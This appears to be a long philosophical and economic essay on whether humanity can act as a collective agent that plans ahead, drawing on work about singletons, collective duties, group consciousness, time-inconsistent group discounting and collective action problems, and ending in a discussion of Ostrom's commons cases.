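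Suppose that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. He could hardly persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the American government closed its physics departments, the dismissed physicists would guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would find out for themselves. Almost everybody would want the knowledge to stay hidden, but it would get out anyway. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom puts this down to luck.

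Of the three features, only the lack of a global mechanism bears directly on whether humanity is an agent. Poor policing limits what states can do, but an agent can be weak. Mixed motives don't rule out agency either, since a company can be an agent despite them. But if a group can't settle a question that its most powerful members care about, it has no decision to carry out.

Even so, "no reliable mechanism" allows for one that works occasionally. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. The case against humanity being an agent would weaken if governments regularly accepted a common body's rulings on their own security and complied even when they lost.

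### One agency at the top

The opposite of semi-anarchy is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a world government, whether democratic or dictatorial, or a sufficiently powerful machine. It could even arise without rulers, if everyone came to share the same values, or if a moral code requiring its followers to favour one another spread until it was in everyone else's interest to join. All of these singletons would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

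According to the EA Forum's entry on "singleton", humanity counts as one if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. But being a singleton is not the same as being a group agent. Under a world dictator, there would be one highest agency but hardly a group agent, for the reason Pettit gave about Hobbes's single spokesman. Under a universal moral code, everybody might behave consistently until they faced a danger the code didn't cover, and then nothing about the group would determine what it did next.

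Conversely, humanity could be an agent without a singleton. Sandberg points out that people can be autonomous despite their conflicting impulses. A world body that managed a single danger, with no power over taxes or borders, could make humanity an agent on that matter.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, because people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. But the trend is less steady than this suggests. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

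He also warns that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to limit the damage. When one state ruins its economy, its people can emigrate or copy a neighbour, and competitors may overtake it.

### More people than the world of 1800

If humanity isn't an agent but states are, we should be able to say what states have that humanity lacks. The political scientist Alexander Wendt's "The State as Person in International Theory" (2004) is the best-known defence of the claim that states really are agents. Scholars of international relations constantly write that one state fears another or wants its territory, though many of them, if pressed, would call this a useful fiction. Wendt says that calling a state a person could mean that it has intentions, that it is a kind of organism, or that it is conscious. Only the first matters here, and it is the easiest to defend, because a state goes on honouring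 its debts and treaties after everyone who signed them has died.

Neither size nor diversity explains why collective agency should stop at the state. India has more than 1.4 billion people, more than the whole world had in 1800, and they speak hundreds of languages. But India has a parliament, courts and a civil service, so a citizen who voted against the government still lives under its laws. Some of this can exist above the state as well. A government in the European Union can lose a vote on a law and still have to apply it, although a member can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

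In "Why a World State is Inevitable", published a year earlier, Wendt argued that the struggle of people and states for recognition will push the world towards a single state, and guessed that this might take a century or two. This is a very long-range forecast of a very unusual event, so it shouldn't carry much weight. But the comparison with India does suggest that humanity lacks agency because it lacks institutions, which people can build, and not because it is the wrong kind of thing to be an agent.

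### Strangers in a subway car

People often say that humanity must end extreme poverty or stop climate change. But if only agents can have duties, and humanity isn't an agent, it is unclear who has these duties.

The philosopher Virginia Held raised the general problem in 1970. She imagined a few strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another. They could easily stop him together, but not alone, and nobody acts. Held thought that we may blame the strangers collectively when any reasonable person could see what they should do. In a later paper on her case, Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, rather than organisation, is central to collective agency.

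In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe grants for the sake of argument that humanity isn't an agent, but claims that it could have duties anyway. He is arguing against the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, who holds that nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do, that being able to do something requires being able to try, and that only agents can try.

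Wringe replies with the example of a leaking boat close to shore. The crew can land it if the passengers who can swim jump out, but one swimmer leaving is not enough, and there is no time to hold a meeting. If the swimmers all stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers can hardly excuse themselves by saying that they weren't a collective agent and so couldn't have saved them. They could have, in the sense that people can lift a rock together. Wringe calls this the "can" of plural agency and distinguishes it from being an agent. For example, in May 2017 Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn could together make the British election close, but they weren't a team.

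Collins disagrees in *Group Duties*. She calls a collection of agents with no shared goals or decision procedure a combination, and holds that combinations can't bear duties. According to the review of *Group Duties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the individual members instead have duties to respond to one another so that they produce the outcome or form a collective that can. Schwenkenbecher takes a position between the two in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, where individuals in an unstructured group hold duties jointly. But Wringe reports that she doesn't extend this to humanity, because its members can't coordinate well enough. *Distributing Collective Obligation* goes furthest and argues that an agent is simply something that can act, so an unstructured collective can be one.

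Humanity's situation is less like the boat than Wringe's argument suggests. On the boat, every swimmer can see that they should jump. On Felix Pinkert's stricter account, a group is immediately able to do something only if one pattern of action stands out and each member believes that her part in it is needed. Wringe rejects this as a condition on duties, but the boat example doesn't settle whether he is right, because the swimmers probably meet the condition. The world could cut its carbon emissions through countless patterns of action, however, and hardly anyone believes that her own part is necessary.

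Another of Held's cases fits better. She says that when the right course isn't obvious, the strangers may be to blame for not organising themselves into a group that could choose one. Wringe gives a similar example in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*. No individual German in 1945 could hold the Nazi leaders legally liable for their crimes, but Germans could have a duty to help build a state with courts that would.

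So Wringe and Collins disagree about who holds the duty but ask much the same of individuals. Neither attributes an ability to plan to humanity. The swimmers do the right thing without a plan because they can all see the water coming in. When a danger is decades away and has several possible remedies, somebody has to choose between them. Humanity may be able to stop burning coal, in the sense that it would stop if everyone did their part, without being able to decide to stop.

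### A planet less intelligent than its microbes

Some writers think the question of agency is too narrow, because a system might regulate itself or behave as a unit without meeting the philosophers' conditions. In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, Adam Frank, David Grinspoon and Sara Walker define planetary intelligence as acquiring and using collective knowledge on a planetary scale, with that knowledge built into how the planet's systems work.

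They describe four stages. In an immature biosphere, life barely affects the planet's air and oceans. In a mature biosphere, life reshapes them and may help keep them stable, as when microbes made oxygen abundant in the earth's atmosphere about 2.5 billion years ago. In an immature technosphere, which is where they place us, technology changes the planet as an unintended side effect. In a mature technosphere, people would deliberately adjust their technology to keep both civilisation and the biosphere going.

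They also propose five properties of a planet with such intelligence. Its intelligence emerges from the whole and isn't found in any part. Information flows through its networks, and that information means something to the system that uses it. The planet is a complex adaptive system, in which local interactions produce large patterns that then influence the parts. Finally, it maintains the conditions of its own existence. They think our civilisation shows most of these properties but fails the last, because it damages the conditions it depends on. On their scheme, the earth today therefore has a lower degree of planetary intelligence than it had when it was home only to a mature biosphere.

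A simple model from related work makes the instability more precise. It uses the ratio

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

Here S is how strongly the climate responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide, P is the carbon dioxide each person produces, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the natural birth rate, and ΔT is the temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. γ doubles if each person produces twice as much carbon dioxide and halves if people can tolerate twice as much warming. When γ is above 1, the civilisation forces the climate into a new state faster than the planet's own processes can respond. In one run, starting from the conditions of 1850, rising temperatures stop the population growing around the year 2800 and halve it within three centuries.

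This ratio doesn't measure knowledge or choice. A small, poor population that had never heard of carbon dioxide could easily have a γ below 1. So stability isn't enough for a mature technosphere, and the paper also requires knowledge of the damage to feed back into behaviour intentionally. It describes the worldwide response to the damaged ozone layer as only a "nascent" example, because individuals and governments still made the decisions locally. According to the paper, the final stage doesn't need a central authority. A benevolent dictator arguably wouldn't count, since control would lie in one place.

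A critical reply in Inference objects that living things age and die after they mature, so a mature stage that lasts indefinitely is an odd ending. It also questions whether anyone can rank biospheres on a single scale of intelligence. And if mature technospheres were common and lasted for billions of years, astronomers might expect to have found some trace of one, though this objection depends on whether such civilisations would spread between the stars or stay quietly at home.

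The claim that humanity is immature would be wrong if the world's institutions repeatedly noticed damage on this scale, corrected it and kept it corrected. The claim that this needs no central authority would be hard to defend if every lasting success depended on one dominant power enforcing it. But even repeated success wouldn't necessarily mean that humanity plans ahead, since the microbes that changed the atmosphere kept the planet habitable without foreseeing anything.

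### An economy that eats

Other writers accept that humanity behaves as a unit but deny that it has any foresight. In "Economics for the future – Beyond the superorganism" (2020), Nate Hagens, who writes on energy and economics, argues that people coordinate through firms and nations to gain a financial surplus. Producing that surplus takes energy, most of it from burning carbon. He calls the combined global result a mindless, energy-hungry superorganism. Nobody designed it, and no government or chief executive controls it.

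The economists John Gowdy and Lisi Krall trace the expansion of human societies to the beginning of agriculture about 10,000 years ago. In "The ultrasocial origin of the Anthropocene" (2013), they compare these societies with those of ants and termites that also grow their own food. Farming made a surplus possible, which favoured larger groups and a finer division of labour. Individuals came to depend on a system that promoted expansion whether or not it made them better off.

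This is close to Bach's picture of the locusts, but it adds a claim about why seeing the danger doesn't help. The world economy looks a little like an agent by the low standard of Pettit's bottle-righting robot. If oil becomes scarce, it finds other fuels, and if demand collapses, governments borrow to revive it. But a simpler explanation is that most firms and governments want growth and each looks for its own way round an obstacle. Drivers in a traffic jam also find side streets, though the jam has no goal. The thesis would improve on this explanation only if it predicted something that we couldn't predict from the wishes of the separate firms and governments.

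It does make one fairly clear prediction, that humanity won't deliberately consume less energy and material than it could. A lasting worldwide cut in fossil fuel use, made by choice while the fuel was still cheap and plentiful, would be strong evidence against it. A cut in one country wouldn't be, because factories can move abroad.

The pandemic of 2020 is a partial counterexample. Governments across the world closed businesses and accepted a fall in output to save lives, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a growth-seeking system was in control. However, people were already dying when governments acted, and most of the restrictions were temporary. The episode shows that governments can stop much of the economy in response to an immediate danger, but it is weak evidence about whether they would do so for one thirty years away.

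## Could a society be conscious, and does planning require it?

When people say that there is nobody "in there" to plan for civilisation, they assume that a society has no inner life and that planning requires one. Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that materialists, who include many philosophers, aren't entitled to the first assumption, though most of us would grant it without much thought. Materialists think that you have experiences and a bowl of chicken soup doesn't because the matter in each is organised differently.

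### Squids, ants and Americans

Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, since a rabbit's brain is a lot like ours. Schwitzgebel thinks they should say the same of creatures with very different bodies that behave as we do. He imagines "supersquids" in an ocean near the star Sirius. A supersquid thinks with its thousand tentacles, which signal to one another by light. It can detach them to hunt, and they still think together as one animal. Supersquids write philosophy about their own experiences, and one has learned English well enough to pass for a human in conversation. It would be odd to say that such an animal stops being conscious when it detaches its tentacles.

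He also imagines visitors from Antares who look like woolly mammoths. They take jobs, marry and enjoy Shakespeare, though they think about ten times more slowly than we do. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects in place of neurons, and no single insect understands Shakespeare. If the visitors are conscious, a group of separate animals can be conscious as a whole. If a rabbit can be conscious without being clever, so can a group.

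He then compares the United States with a brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with roughly 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Most of what Americans look at is the work of other people. If one three-hundredth of this stimulation counts as information passing between people, the total is

3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

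Schwitzgebel admits that the quantity of information isn't enough, because an enormous download presumably feels nothing. But the United States also uses its information to pursue goals. Its army goes around mountains, and its astronomers watch for asteroids. The Census Bureau counts the population and the Pentagon monitors its own actions, which he regards as a kind of self-representation. He thinks the country does at least as well as a rabbit by these standards.

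The sum is generous, since it treats light from a neighbour's fence as a message from the neighbour. A smaller number would barely weaken the argument, though, because mice seem to be conscious with fewer than 10⁸ neurons. The comparison with rabbits and aliens is a bigger problem. We credit rabbits with feelings largely because their brains resemble ours, and we would credit the aliens from Antares with feelings because they talk about them. The United States has neither our kind of brain nor anything much like a report of its own experience. When a president says that the nation is grieving, he is talking about its citizens. So the argument works only if the features that brains and countries share, such as complex information processing and flexible pursuit of goals, are what make rabbits and aliens conscious.

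Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has given a reason to believe the conclusion or only a challenge to materialists to explain what the country lacks. He also suggests that humanity may be a weaker candidate for consciousness than the United States, which does far more as a unit.

### The price of saying no

One reply is that a conscious being can't have conscious parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed such a rule for pain in the 1960s. His only argument was that it would be absurd for a swarm of bees to feel pain as one animal. Ned Block objected that if a tiny conscious creature took over the work of one neuron in your brain, you would go on behaving as before, but by Putnam's rule you would no longer feel anything.

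François Kammerer has proposed a narrower rule. Roughly, a larger thing isn't conscious if it seems so only because some of its parts consciously think about it. This would exclude the United States, which depends on people who think about it, but would still allow the mammoths to be conscious, because their insects don't know the mammoths exist.

In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) replies by imagining a man called Leo who manages video feeds from a deep-sea trench. Without knowing it, he is helping a conscious group to see the trench. He later learns about the group, becomes depressed, and keeps working only because he feels he owes it to the group. Leo now does his part only because of his thoughts about the group, so on one reading of Kammerer's rule the group can no longer see the trench, even though it behaves exactly as before. Kammerer could set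 a stricter test for when a group depends on such thoughts, but if the test is too strict, his rule may exclude nothing.

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers another reason to deny that countries are conscious. It ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Under its "exclusion postulate", when one integrated system contains another, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. People presumably have a higher Φ than their countries, so only the people are conscious. But suppose a country held an election with so many questions on the ballot that its Φ rose to just below that of its voters. One more postal vote could then raise the country's Φ above theirs and make every voter lose consciousness at once, without changing how they behave.

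The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness needs fast, closely synchronised activity like that in brains. Messages between citizens are much too slow for that. But requiring this of any conscious being could also rule out aliens just like us except that their thoughts took hours. Synchrony isn't sufficient either, because the brain is intensely synchronised during some seizures in which people lose consciousness.

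Nearly all of these strange consequences concern imaginary beings. If a rule gives the right answer for every real animal and the wrong one only for people with tiny creatures living in their brains, we might reasonably keep it. We would still need some reason for the rule besides our wish to deny that countries are conscious.

### What the FBI knows

Christian List, Pettit's co-author, thinks that groups can be agents without having experiences. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2015) distinguishes awareness from experience. The FBI can be aware of a fact in the sense that it can report the fact and act on it. In a similar sense, a university can sleep through the holidays, with its offices shut and its email on automatic reply, and wake up if there is a scandal. These examples don't show whether either group has experiences.

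To decide whether a society could be conscious, we need a principle that connects how a system works with whether it feels anything. List rejects several candidates, including the principle that every agent is conscious, because thermostats might then count, and the principle that consciousness requires thoughts about one's own thoughts, because most animals would then probably lack it. He tentatively adopts the principle that a system can be highly conscious only if it has a high Φ, a measure of integrated information.

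He uses a simplified definition of Φ for a system of on-off switches. He divides the system into two parts, keeps the present state of the first fixed, sets the second at random, and measures in bits how uncertain this makes the first part's next state. He then swaps the parts, repeats the measurement, and adds the two results. Φ is this total at the system's weakest division, the one where the total is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part.

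If each switch only reverses itself, no switch depends on any other and Φ is zero. Four switches could instead form a ring, with each copying the one on its left. If you divide the ring into two pairs of neighbours, only one switch in each pair depends on the other pair. That is one bit in each direction, so Φ is two bits. A ring of four hundred switches also has a Φ of two bits, because you can still divide it by cutting it in two places. Size alone therefore doesn't give a country a high Φ.

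List expects most organisations to have a low Φ. A company consists of departments that depend more on their own staff than on one another. He thinks that if random devices replaced some directors, the rest of the board would carry on in a fairly orderly way. Most information processing also happens inside people's heads, not between them. He concludes that an organisation's Φ doesn't come close even to a mouse's. Nobody can check this, because calculating Φ would require a complete wiring diagram and is probably far too hard.

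Max Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, replies that List overlooks more tightly connected groups. If one player in a tennis doubles pair moved at random, the other would have to cover the whole court. Long-term partners often rely on each other to remember some things, so the couple develops a shared memory. Kramer suggests that a group's experience might last only as long as its task, so a company would be unconscious outside working hours. Kramer also suggests that a platoon might see and hear but have no sense of touch.

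The tennis players do depend on each other, but the weakest division of the pair presumably runs between them, since they exchange only a few shouts and glances while far more happens inside each head. Kramer wants to count only information relevant to the group's task, but the formal measure doesn't distinguish between tasks. So List seems to be right about this if integrated information theory is correct, which remains controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a possible system that would have a very high Φ while only doing mechanical calculations. His example challenges the claim that a high Φ is sufficient for consciousness, but List's argument only requires it to be necessary. If it isn't necessary either, the argument fails.

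*Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017) applies a version of the measure to real groups of people and computers. Its results are consistent with the speculation that the internet, if it is conscious at all, is becoming more so, but they don't show that any group is conscious.

### How a chess engine turns down a pawn

Even if Schwitzgebel is right, that wouldn't mean the United States can plan. Most people think rabbits are conscious, but no rabbit has planned decades ahead. Some machines also plan, in at least a modest sense, without any accepted sign of feeling.

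A traditional chess engine lists its legal moves, then the opponent's possible replies to each, then its own next moves, and so on, until it has a branching tree of positions. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches, for example by counting pieces and checking how safe the kings are. Then it works backwards, on the assumption that the engine will always play its best move and the opponent will always play the move that is worst for the engine. This gives a score for each move it could make now, and it plays the one with the highest.

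Suppose the engine can either take a pawn or retreat a knight. If it takes the pawn, one reply leaves it slightly ahead (+1), but another traps its queen (−8). If it retreats, the two replies lead to scores of 0 and +0.5. Taking the pawn is therefore worth −8 and retreating is worth 0, so the engine retreats. It gives up an immediate gain because of what would happen later, which critics say civilisation can't do.

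The engine starts a new search every turn and never commits itself to anything, so it has no intentions in Bratman's sense, and one could object that it isn't really planning. But it needs such intentions less than we do, because it is never tired or tempted and its goal is the same on move thirty as on move twenty. When it fails, its search may simply have stopped one move too early.

Feelings do seem to help people plan. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who still did well on intelligence tests after an operation on a brain tumour but felt very little emotion. Elliot could think of many courses of action, yet he couldn't manage his working day and made ruinous decisions about money. This suggests that a planner needs some way of weighing outcomes. Feelings may do that for most people, as the scores do for the engine.

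Natural selection, by contrast, produces complex designs without any planning. Animals differ from one another, some leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit some of the differences. Over enough generations this process can produce an eye. But selection can't favour a change now because it will be useful later. For example, one of the nerves to a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, round a large artery and back up, a detour of several metres. The route was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors and grew longer as necks did. An engineer would have moved the nerve. So we can't conclude that anybody planned a society's institutions, such as its language or system of markets, just because they are intricate and work well.

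### The planner's own next move

Unlike natural selection, the engine represents its own future moves, which fill every second layer of the tree. It can evaluate retreating the knight now only because it has computed the moves it could make next.

Any planner needs a model of what it will be able to do and what it will actually do. The engine can predict itself fairly easily, because it will choose its later moves by the same rule it uses now. A smoker who intends to stop after the holidays has a harder task, because his behaviour is less reliable. If he wrongly assumes he will have more willpower in January, his plan fails even though he was right about what cigarettes do to his lungs.

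So self-understanding seems to make possible much of the planning that we might have thought required felt experience. It can be narrower than Bach's "sentience", since the engine has no model of its place in the universe. But it isn't enough by itself, since a smoker who correctly predicts that he will give in still has to act on that prediction, for example by asking his wife to hide the cigarettes.

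### Who reads the census?

Humanity has plenty of information with which to model itself. Statisticians estimate its population, climate scientists calculate the effects of its emissions, and several organisations list the dangers it faces. Whether this information amounts to a planner's self-model depends on how it is used.

The US census, held every ten years, determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. After the 2020 census, Texas gained two and California lost one. But after the 1920 census, which showed people moving to the cities, Congress couldn't agree on a new distribution and kept the old one for the rest of the decade. The country had a reasonably accurate picture of itself and didn't act on it. In 1929 Congress passed a law to make redistribution automatic. The United Nations also publishes careful population estimates, but hardly anything changes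 automatically when they come out.

Climate models look more like the chess engine's tree. Scientists feed in different paths for future emissions and calculate how much warming each would cause. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses this research, gave best estimates for late this century that ranged from about 1.4°C on the lowest path to 4.4°C on the highest. Other analysts estimate where present policies are leading, so humanity even has forecasts of its own behaviour. But while the engine uses its scores to choose a move and then makes it, the panel doesn't tell governments which path to take, and no other body can choose one for the world. The results go to about two hundred governments, most of which control only a small part of the outcome.

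The World Economic Forum's annual *Global Risks Report* has the same limitation. It ranks dangers to the whole world, but the Forum can't assign anyone to deal with them. A company's risk register, by contrast, normally names a person responsible for each risk.

A forecast of what humanity will do cannot help humanity change course unless some institution can act on it, just as even a very accurate weather forecast does not change the weather. Governments have sometimes created such an institution for a single problem. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientific panels report to regular meetings of the member states, which have tightened the limits on ozone-destroying chemicals several times.

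### Can a company be sorry?

Consciousness may matter more for how we ought to treat a group than for whether it can plan. List suggests that an agent must be capable of experience to matter morally in its own right. If groups can't have experiences, we can still hold an oil company responsible for a spill, but we should give it only those rights that serve individuals. He applies this to *Citizens United*, the 2010 case in which the US Supreme Court extended some free-speech rights to corporations, and argues that corporations have a weaker claim to unrestricted free speech than people do.

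If Schwitzgebel is right, breaking up a country might harm the country itself as well as its citizens. He doesn't know whether conscious groups would have rights, and the moral implications worry him. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* (2026) argues that things can go well or badly for a state or a corporation, because well-being is less closely tied to consciousness than most philosophers think. This would help Ord, who wants to talk about humanity's interests without claiming that humanity feels anything.

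Responsibility may also depend on consciousness. In *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, Baddorf (2016) argues against the view that groups can be responsible in ways that don't reduce to the responsibility of their members. As Kramer summarises the argument, a group without consciousness has no mind, and nothing without a mind can be accountable. If so, a company could plan and carry out a fraud, but only its members would be accountable.

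The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers takes a similar view of corporations in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012). He accepts that a corporation can have its own goals, plans and actions, but thinks it is unlikely to be conscious in any meaningful sense. He says that emotions and responsibility mean something very different for corporations than for people, if they apply at all. For example, a company can apologise, pay compensation and change its rules, but it can't feel remorse if it feels nothing. Kuipers also notes that people can easily set up dummy corporations to hide who is responsible.

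The lack of remorse could make it harder for a company to follow through on its plans. Someone tempted to break a promise may keep it because he knows he would feel bad afterwards. A company has to rely on something else, such as fines, its reputation or its directors' shame. Shame is unlikely to restrain the directors much if they will retire long before the damage appears.

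## Why can far-sighted people make short-sighted choices together?

Directors who will retire before their decisions cause damage have an obvious reason to neglect it. But a group can also neglect the future when its members foresee the consequences perfectly, care about them and will live to see them. This can happen because some members are more patient than others, because each would rather leave the sacrifices to the rest, or because the people in charge expect someone else to take over before the work brings any benefit.

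### Ten now or thirteen next year

Economists measure a person's patience by her *discount factor*, the weight she gives to a benefit a year from now relative to the same benefit today. Suppose Nora has a discount factor of 0.9, Tom has one of 0.5, and they own a small wood together. If they fell the trees as soon as they are ready, each gets 10 units of benefit. If they wait another year, each gets 13.

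Either of them alone would make a plan and keep to it. Nora counts 13 units next year as 13 × 0.9 = 11.7 units now, so she always prefers to wait. Tom counts them as 6.5 and always prefers to fell. Their preferences don't depend on how far off the choice is, because delay shrinks both options in the same proportion.

Now suppose they decide together by averaging their valuations, with equal weight for each.

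| Years until the benefit | Nora's weight | Tom's weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.0005 | 0.157 |

If the trees are ready today, felling is worth 10 to the pair and waiting is worth 13 × 0.70 = 9.1, so they fell. If the trees will be ready in ten years, felling is worth 1.75 and waiting 2.04, so they plan to wait. They keep to this plan for eight years. In the ninth, with one year to go, felling is worth slightly more than waiting, 7.0 against 6.9, and when the trees are ready they fell them.

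Economists use the term *time inconsistency* for choosing a plan for later and then reversing it when the time comes, despite learning nothing new. Neither Nora's nor Tom's preferences have changed. Ten years ahead, Tom hardly cares what happens to the trees, so Nora's preference decides the plan. On the day, waiting would leave Tom 3.5 units worse off and Nora only 1.7 units better off. As with the chemical company's board, the apparent loss of resolve comes from how the group combines its members' views.

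In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, the economists Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that a group with shared tastes but different discount factors always has this bias towards the present if it maximises a weighted sum of its members' benefits. The further ahead the group looks, the closer its year-to-year discount factor comes to that of its most patient member. In a large population whose discount factors range evenly from 0 to 1, the group's weight on a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t). Psychologists and economists often use this curve, known as hyperbolic discounting, to describe individuals who give in to temptation. So an economist who looked only at a population's average behaviour might conclude that people are weak-willed, even if every one of them was consistent.

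### A compromise that both would regret

Nora and Tom could try to avoid the problem by agreeing on a discount factor of 0.7, halfway between their own. A single fixed number would make them consistent. But suppose that someone offers each of them 48 extra units now and 100 extra units in two years, if they give up 140 units next year. They would value the offer like this:

- Nora: 48 − (0.9 × 140) + (0.81 × 100) = 3
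- Tom: 48 − (0.5 × 140) + (0.25 × 100) = 3
- The compromise: 48 − (0.7 × 140) + (0.49 × 100) = −1

Tom and Nora both want to accept the offer, but the rule they agreed on requires them to refuse. Tom likes that it brings something forward, and Nora likes that it also puts something off.

Jackson and Yariv use examples of this kind to prove a general theorem, which they published as *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015). It concerns a group whose members each have a fixed discount factor, though not all the same one, and who choose a single stream of benefits for everyone over several periods. The group ranks these streams by a reasonably smooth measure of how good they are. The theorem then adds two conditions:

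- *Unanimity.* If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- *Time consistency.* The group's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a year later, and it doesn't depend on years in which the two streams are identical.

Only a dictatorial ranking meets both conditions. The group's discount factor has to equal that of one member, and if no two members have the same discount factor, the group adopts that member's preferences and ignores everyone else's.

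The theorem applies only when plans can spread benefits over several periods. For a single benefit like the timber, Nora and Tom's compromise would do no harm. But most long-term policies have costs and benefits in many years, so this restriction excludes few of them.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. If no majority shares a discount factor and the choice of plans is wide enough, the votes can go round in a circle, as they did with the three bills in Congress. The member with the middle discount factor can't always prevent this by forming a majority with the people on either side of her. Members may care about what they get at once, about the total, or about how evenly it comes, and each of these concerns divides the group differently.

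### The twins and the oil field

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency asks for too much. In the ordinary sense, a group is consistent if it later wants to do what it planned. Jackson and Yariv also assume that it applies the same rule every year, with the same weights, as though it were starting afresh. Millner and Heal call this *time invariance*. A group that gives it up can be consistent without a dictator, as long as its members' weights change over time in a particular way:

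weight after τ years ∝ starting weight × (discount factor)^τ

The group then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Nora and Tom start with half each. After ten years Nora's share is 0.349 ÷ (0.349 + 0.001), or about 99.7 per cent. Together they now value 13 units next year at about 11.7 units today, so they let the trees grow, as planned.

Tom might reasonably ask why he should lose nearly all his say. Millner and Heal answer with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at sixty. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner gives each of them half. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers. A planner who started afresh would see two seventy-year-olds with unequal savings, and would give some of Bertha's money to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed the money she spent. The shifting weights take her past spending into account, because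 they are equivalent to keeping equal weights for ever but counting the whole of each person's life, including the part that is over.

This seems right for the twins but fits Tom less well. He has had nothing from the wood yet, and he loses his say only because he cared little about this day when it was far off.

Their other example is closer to the situation of a civilisation. A nation discovers an oil field large enough to last for generations. Each generation decides how much to extract, and in each, some citizens want to spend the proceeds quickly while others want to save them for their descendants. The impatient citizens of the next generation haven't yet had a turn to spend, since they weren't born, and they will probably demand as much say as their grandparents had. Millner and Heal therefore think that starting afresh is the more realistic assumption here, whether or not it is a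 good way to decide.

The planner can also split the twins' inheritance and then leave each sister to be as patient as she likes with her share. A nation can't divide the climate this way, because its patient and impatient citizens have to live in the same one.

### Five states and one bill

Disagreement about patience can't be the whole explanation, because a group can fail when all its members are equally patient. Suppose that five states face a common danger. Each can pay 10 to reduce it, and each payment is worth 4 to every state, including the one that pays. A state's result depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four pay:

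| Others who pay | Result if it pays | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

Each state ends up with 10 if all five pay, and with 0 if none does. But whatever the others do, a state is better off by 6 if it doesn't pay, because it saves 10 and loses only 4. The states face a *collective action problem*, because if they all reason this way, nobody pays, though they would all prefer that everybody did.

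States can foresee a shared benefit and still decline to pay for it, because each receives only part of the benefit its payment produces. Suppose each of five states can pay 10 today, and each payment gives all five a benefit worth 4 in fifty years. A state that cares as much about that distant year as about this one has a discount factor of 1, but it still gets back only 4 for its 10. Better forecasts or more patience wouldn't change its decision. It would have to care about the other four states as well, since each payment is worth 20 to the five together.

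Impatience can make the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of seven years, the joint benefit of 20 is worth less than 10 today, and the states would no longer want the project even if they trusted one another completely. But they can still fail without any impatience. This, unlike a lack of forecasts, explains how Bach's locusts could see what was coming and carry on.

One reply is that states usually meet again. Suppose that the same choice comes up every year, and that each state will pay as long as everyone has paid so far, and never again once anyone has failed to. With a discount factor of d, a state that always pays gets 10 a year, worth 10/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 16 once and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good if

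10/(1 − d) ≥ 16, which means d ≥ 0.375

Even Tom is patient enough for that. So patience does help once the others can respond to what a state does.

How quickly the others can respond also matters. If they take k years to notice the cheating, the cheat collects 16 in each of those years, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.375. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 will pay if the others would notice within nine years, but not if they would need ten. With long-term dangers, they often would need at least that long, because it can take decades to find out whether anyone's contribution made a difference. Inspectors who can check the payments directly, without waiting for the results, would therefore help a lot.

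Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If every state expects the others to refuse, refusing is still its best choice every year. To carry out the threat, each loyal state would also have to forgo 10 a year for ever to punish one cheat, and would be strongly tempted to forgive. And if a danger calls for one large payment, there is no later payment that states can threaten to withhold.

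### Whose turn is it at the good spot?

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of people who share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation system, and found that many had solved their problem without a private owner or orders from a government. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than he could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they began to draw lots for starting places each season, and each boat then moved along one place a day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones.

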